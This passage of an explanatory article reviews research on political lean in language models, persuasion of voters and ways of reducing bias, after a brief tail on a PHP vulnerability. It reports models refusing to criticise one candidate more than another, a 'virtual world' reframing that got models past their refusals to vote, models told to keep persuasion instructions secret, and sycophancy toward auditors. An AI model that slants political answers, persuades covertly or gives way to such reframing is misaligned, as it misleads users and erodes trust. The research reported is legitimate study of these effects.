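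Repair was still the weak point. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years. Leaving a bug that nobody can exploit is reasonable when others are more urgent, but it becomes riskier once AI can help someone turn that bug into a working attack. Whittaker notes that PHP is badly underfunded, and that bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. At the end of October, many servers still hadn't received the fixes.

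In November, another flaw, phpAfterShell, reopened the same route of attack, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. By December 3, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security field had overreacted in October. That is a fair question because there are few known break-ins, though the count excludes any that haven't been detected.

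## Do language models lean politically, and can they change how people vote?

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that language models favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that a short conversation with a model moved US voters slightly toward Biden. Later studies have found a similar lean in most newer models. They also show that chatbots can change people's political views, but mainly when the chatbots are instructed to argue for a side. The most careful test so far found no effect when models simply discussed an issue.

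### A simulated election

The team asked 18 models to vote in the 2024 presidential election, 100 times each. A model had to answer with one of the two candidates' names, and the team swapped the order of the names in half the runs. GPT-4-Turbo, Solar and the Claude models refused more than half the time, so the team told them that the election took place "in a virtual world", after which they always voted.

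Sixteen of the 18 models chose Biden every time. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times and Stanford's Alpaca 84 times. Ten models, several of them newer, also mostly preferred Kamala Harris to Trump, a Democrat to a Republican, and Labour to the Conservatives in Britain. The exception was Gemini Pro 1.5, which always chose Harris over Trump but always chose the Republican when the prompt named only the parties.

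A model that votes the same way a hundred times has a stable choice, but its lean may still be slight, since a person with a slight preference for one candidate would also vote the same way every time. The models also couldn't abstain, and few people who use a chatbot order it to vote.

### Where the lean comes from

The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Potter and colleagues took 45 topics from Ballotpedia, an election reference site, and asked what each candidate's policies were, what good they did and what harm they did. Each of the 18 models answered all 270 questions ten times, producing 48,600 answers.

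Software then scored each answer on whether the model refused, how many words it wrote, and how positive its wording was, from −1 to 1. Before scoring refusals and positivity, the team replaced the candidates' names with "A" and "B", because the refusal detector was more likely to count an answer about Trump as a refusal.

| Measure | Question | Biden | Trump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | Positive impacts | 15.8% | 21.0% |
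| Refusals | Negative impacts | 35.6% | 16.9% |
| Average length in words | Positive impacts | 170 | 147 |
| Average length in words | Negative impacts | 144 | 165 |
| Wording score | Positive impacts | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| Wording score | Negative impacts | −0.046 | −0.120 |

The refusals are the strongest evidence because the questions differed only in the candidate's name, yet models declined to criticize Biden's policies about twice as often as Trump's. The wording score is weaker evidence because it comes from a dictionary of positive and negative words. A fair summary of a deportation plan will probably contain more negative words than a fair summary of a subsidy plan.

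To find out where the lean arises, the team compared three instruction-tuned models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning further trains a model to answer requests helpfully and acceptably. In the simulated election, the base version of Llama-3-70B gave Trump 15 votes and the base version of Mixtral gave him 53, while their instruction-tuned versions gave him none. Both versions of Qwen voted for Biden every time. The base models' wording also differed less between the candidates, with a gap of 0.127 on the neutral questions, compared with 0.184 for the tuned models.

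This suggests the later training strengthens a lean that is already partly there. But the comparison covers only three pairs of models, and base models answer questions erratically. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was listed first, which looks more like a tendency to pick the first option than a political preference.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence. In its latest revision, the researchers asked three other pairs of models the policy questions from a large survey of US voters. Two of the base models scored near the political center in both survey years, and the third did in one. All three tuned versions moved left, to around the position of people who call themselves strong Democrats. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options to check for the problem seen in Llama-3, and dropped a fourth pair because its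 base model had that problem.

Neither study identifies which part of the training causes the lean. Potter and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be truthful also moved left, so developers may produce a political lean without intending to.

### The experiment with voters

In May and June 2024 the team recruited 935 registered US voters online. Of these, 695 had a five-exchange conversation with Claude-3-Opus, Llama-3-70B or GPT-4-Turbo. The other 240, the control group, instead wrote down their thoughts on the candidates and their policies. Before and after, everyone divided 100 percentage points between Biden and Trump to show which way they leaned.

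The team told the models to lead the discussion, keep it on a subjective comparison of the two candidates, include "YOUR OWN SUBJECTIVE THOUGHTS" on the candidates' policies in every reply, and keep these instructions secret. It didn't tell them to persuade anyone, but the setup was very different from a user asking a chatbot a factual question about a candidate's tax plan.

All three models favored Biden in the conversations, even with Trump supporters. People who started out undecided moved the most.

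| Initial preference | People | Average share for Biden before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden | 317 | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 66 | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| Trump | 312 | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Everyone | 695 | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Most Trump supporters didn't change how strongly they supported him. Fifty-eight of them, or 19 percent, reduced their support, by 16 points on average, while 15 people increased theirs. Some of those whose support stayed the same or grew complained that the model sounded like a Democrat.

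Of the 312 Trump supporters, 225 began at 100 percent for Trump and could move only toward Biden, so careless answers alone would produce some apparent movement in that direction. But 253 of the 317 Biden supporters began at 100 percent for Biden, and their group's average didn't change. Carelessness should have affected both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

### How many people switched

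The paper's best-known result is that Biden's lead over Trump grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The team counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 percent as a voter for that candidate. Among the 695 people in the sample, Biden led by 317 votes to 312 before the conversations and by 333 to 301 afterward. His lead grew from 5 votes to 32, and the 27-vote increase was 3.9 percent of the sample.

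Someone who switches from Trump to Biden changes the lead by two votes, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Direct switches by 1.9 percent of the sample, about 14 people, would therefore have been enough to produce the change in the lead. In a race with 100,000 voters, the same percentage-point change would take about 1,940 switchers.

In the experiment, only five people switched from Trump to Biden. Sixteen undecided people chose Biden, and eight Trump supporters became undecided. Seven people moved the other way, two from undecided to Trump and five from Biden to undecided. With so few people moving, chance could shift the 3.9-point change by about two points in either direction. But the result doesn't depend much on how the team defined a vote. When the team later counted everyone between 40 and 60 percent as undecided, the margin still grew from 0.3 to 3.7 points.

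### What caused the shift

The change in the voting margin compares the same people before and after, and the paper doesn't report that figure for the control group. It does compare the two groups on the 100-point split, and the smaller differences there are the better estimate of the conversations' effect. After adjusting for starting preferences, people who talked to GPT-4 ended up 2.3 points closer to Biden than the control group, compared with 1.7 points for Claude-3 and 1.5 for Llama-3.

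Even in this comparison, the team can't have randomly assigned most participants to talk or write, because it collected only 50 of the 250 original control responses on a day when it was also running conversations. But the groups were similar in age, party, income and almost everything else the team measured, which makes a serious distortion less likely.

It is also unclear whether the models' political lean caused the shift. Llama-3 was the most pro-Biden of the three and GPT-4 the least, yet GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect. The differences between the models could be chance. The conversations also often gave people information they hadn't known. To separate the effect of that information from the effect of the lean, the study would have needed a neutral model or one that favored Trump, and it had neither. Potter and colleagues leave the question to later research.

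They do suggest the influence could grow with use, because many participants wanted to keep talking about politics with a model. One man who went from 100 to 60 percent for Trump called his conversation "hands down the best one I have had talking to anyone about politics". But the paper doesn't report how many people felt this way. Those whose support for Trump fell tended to like AI more afterward, while 32 Trump supporters whose support didn't change liked it less. Outside an experiment, the second group might stop using the chatbot or choose one they agree with.

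### Would it change real votes?

People may not vote the way they say they will, and nobody could check these stated preferences against real votes because Biden left the race on July 21, a month after the last conversations. The team also measured people's views only once afterward, within the same session. Potter, Rand and colleagues (2025) acknowledge both problems in *LLMs' Potential Influences on Our Democracy*. They note that political persuasion usually fades, but that an earlier experiment using GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. They call for field experiments.

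Participants may also have guessed what the study was about, since they answered the same question before and after a conversation about the candidates. Potter and colleagues reply that the control group answered the same questions under the same conditions. That accounts for the effect of being asked twice, but not for politeness toward a partner who has just made a case for Biden, because the control group had no partner.

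Later research has measured some kinds of behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies with 14,779 British adults, in which models tried to persuade people to support a cause. The conversations had sizable effects on what people did, including whether they signed a real petition with their name and email address. But signing a petition takes a minute and no opponent campaigns against it, so the result may not carry over to a presidential vote.

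### Deliberate persuasion and ordinary conversation

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, included a comparison that *Hidden Persuaders* lacked. They randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them which. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking with the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

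Here the model's bias was clearly the cause, and noticing it didn't protect people. But Fisher and colleagues had instructed the models to be partisan, and the other task used topics far more obscure than presidential candidates, such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm opinions.

Two studies from December 2025 tested persuasion on a larger scale. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had models argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that training and prompting a model to persuade made it more effective but less accurate.

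In the most important follow-up, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues reversed one of their own findings. Their early version, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (2025), compared 31 models and reported that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its view, even when they were only looking for information. The revision, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, covers 43 models and includes a new experiment with 1,523 people, for which the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

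Participants talked with a model for three minutes about proposals on guns, immigration, policing or taxes. The researchers told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. On average across both groups, the conversations moved people 3.5 points toward the model's side, but the models told to argue for a side accounted for all of that shift. The estimated effect of the others was −0.2 points, and that estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

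This result doesn't contradict *Hidden Persuaders*, because its models weren't behaving naturally either. They were told to give an opinion in every reply, which puts them somewhere between the two conditions. The topics and measures also differed. But the result does weaken the suggestion in *Hidden Persuaders* that routine use could shift people's politics unintentionally. It is still unknown whether effects too small for this experiment to detect could build up over months of use.

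How chatbots compare with human campaigners depends on the kind of persuasion tested. Potter and colleagues noted that the effect they measured was larger than many found for traditional campaigning, but warned that the studies measure different things. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) made a direct comparison and found no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. In written conversation, AI did better than human experts, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). But a chatbot that wins a written debate isn't necessarily the better campaign tool, because a video reaches people who would never agree to the debate.

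### Do current models still lean?

Most of the newer models tested in 2026 lean liberal, like those in *Hidden Persuaders*. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100, the most conservative, to 100, the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that this average can't be distinguished from zero.

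The size of the lean depends heavily on the test. When *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* had models answer as voters, all of them fell on the Democratic side, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the most conservative on that test. When the same models voted on bills from Congress, most looked moderate on the main divide between the parties. The researchers also found that a model can look moderate on average because its strongly partisan positions on separate issues cancel out.

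They then tested something closer to everyday use by giving five newer models political questions that real people had asked ChatGPT. Three other models judged the answers and rated most of them neutral, from 64 percent for Mistral Large 3 to about 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. As a share of all answers, the gap ranged from 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral. The judges often disagreed with one another, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction was the same for all five models.

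This partly answers the objection that a model's choice in a simulated election need not affect its ordinary answers. The lean does show up in ordinary answers, but much more weakly than a vote of 100 to 0 suggests. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect this difference. It found patterns inside models that represent ideology. These patterns carried over well to detecting bias in text but less well to simulated voting, so the two tasks may draw on partly different things in the model.

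The tests may add to the lean they measure. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that they partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. If a questionnaire reads as if a liberal researcher wrote it, the model's answers may shift to match. *Hidden Persuaders* offers some support for this, since its models favored Biden more strongly when talking with his supporters. But they also favored him when talking with Trump supporters, which sycophancy can't explain.

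### Reducing the lean

Potter and her co-authors tried one technical remedy, representation engineering, on two Llama 3.1 models. They recorded the models' internal activity while the models imitated a typical Democrat and then a political independent, and calculated the difference. They could then push the activity toward the independent pattern while a model wrote an answer. In their examples, a model that had voted for Biden now chose neither candidate. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar method can push answers in either direction, so the technique could also make a model more partisan.

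*LLMs' Potential Influences on Our Democracy* calls the Llama results promising, but asks whether such changes would make models less capable and whether neutrality is the right goal. It suggests factual accuracy as an alternative. A model that gives equal space to both sides on whether humans are warming the climate would be balanced but misleading. By the same reasoning, some influence on voters could be good if a model corrects false beliefs. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* makes a similar argument about the tests. It objects that one report counts doubts about tariffs as left-wing, despite ample evidence that tariffs do harm.

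Accuracy can't settle every political disagreement, because many are about values. For example, whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on whose interests count, which facts can't decide. The same post also proposes building models that represent several viewpoints, but warns that people might use only the ones they already agree with.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible because even a moderate position is political, so developers should aim to approximate it. CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a measurable approximation. Researchers would ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. This test would have caught the uneven refusals in *Hidden Persuaders*,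 because Trump supporters would be unlikely to approve of a model that criticizes his policies but declines to criticize Biden's. It would work less well where one side rejects the facts, since an accurate answer might never win that side's approval.
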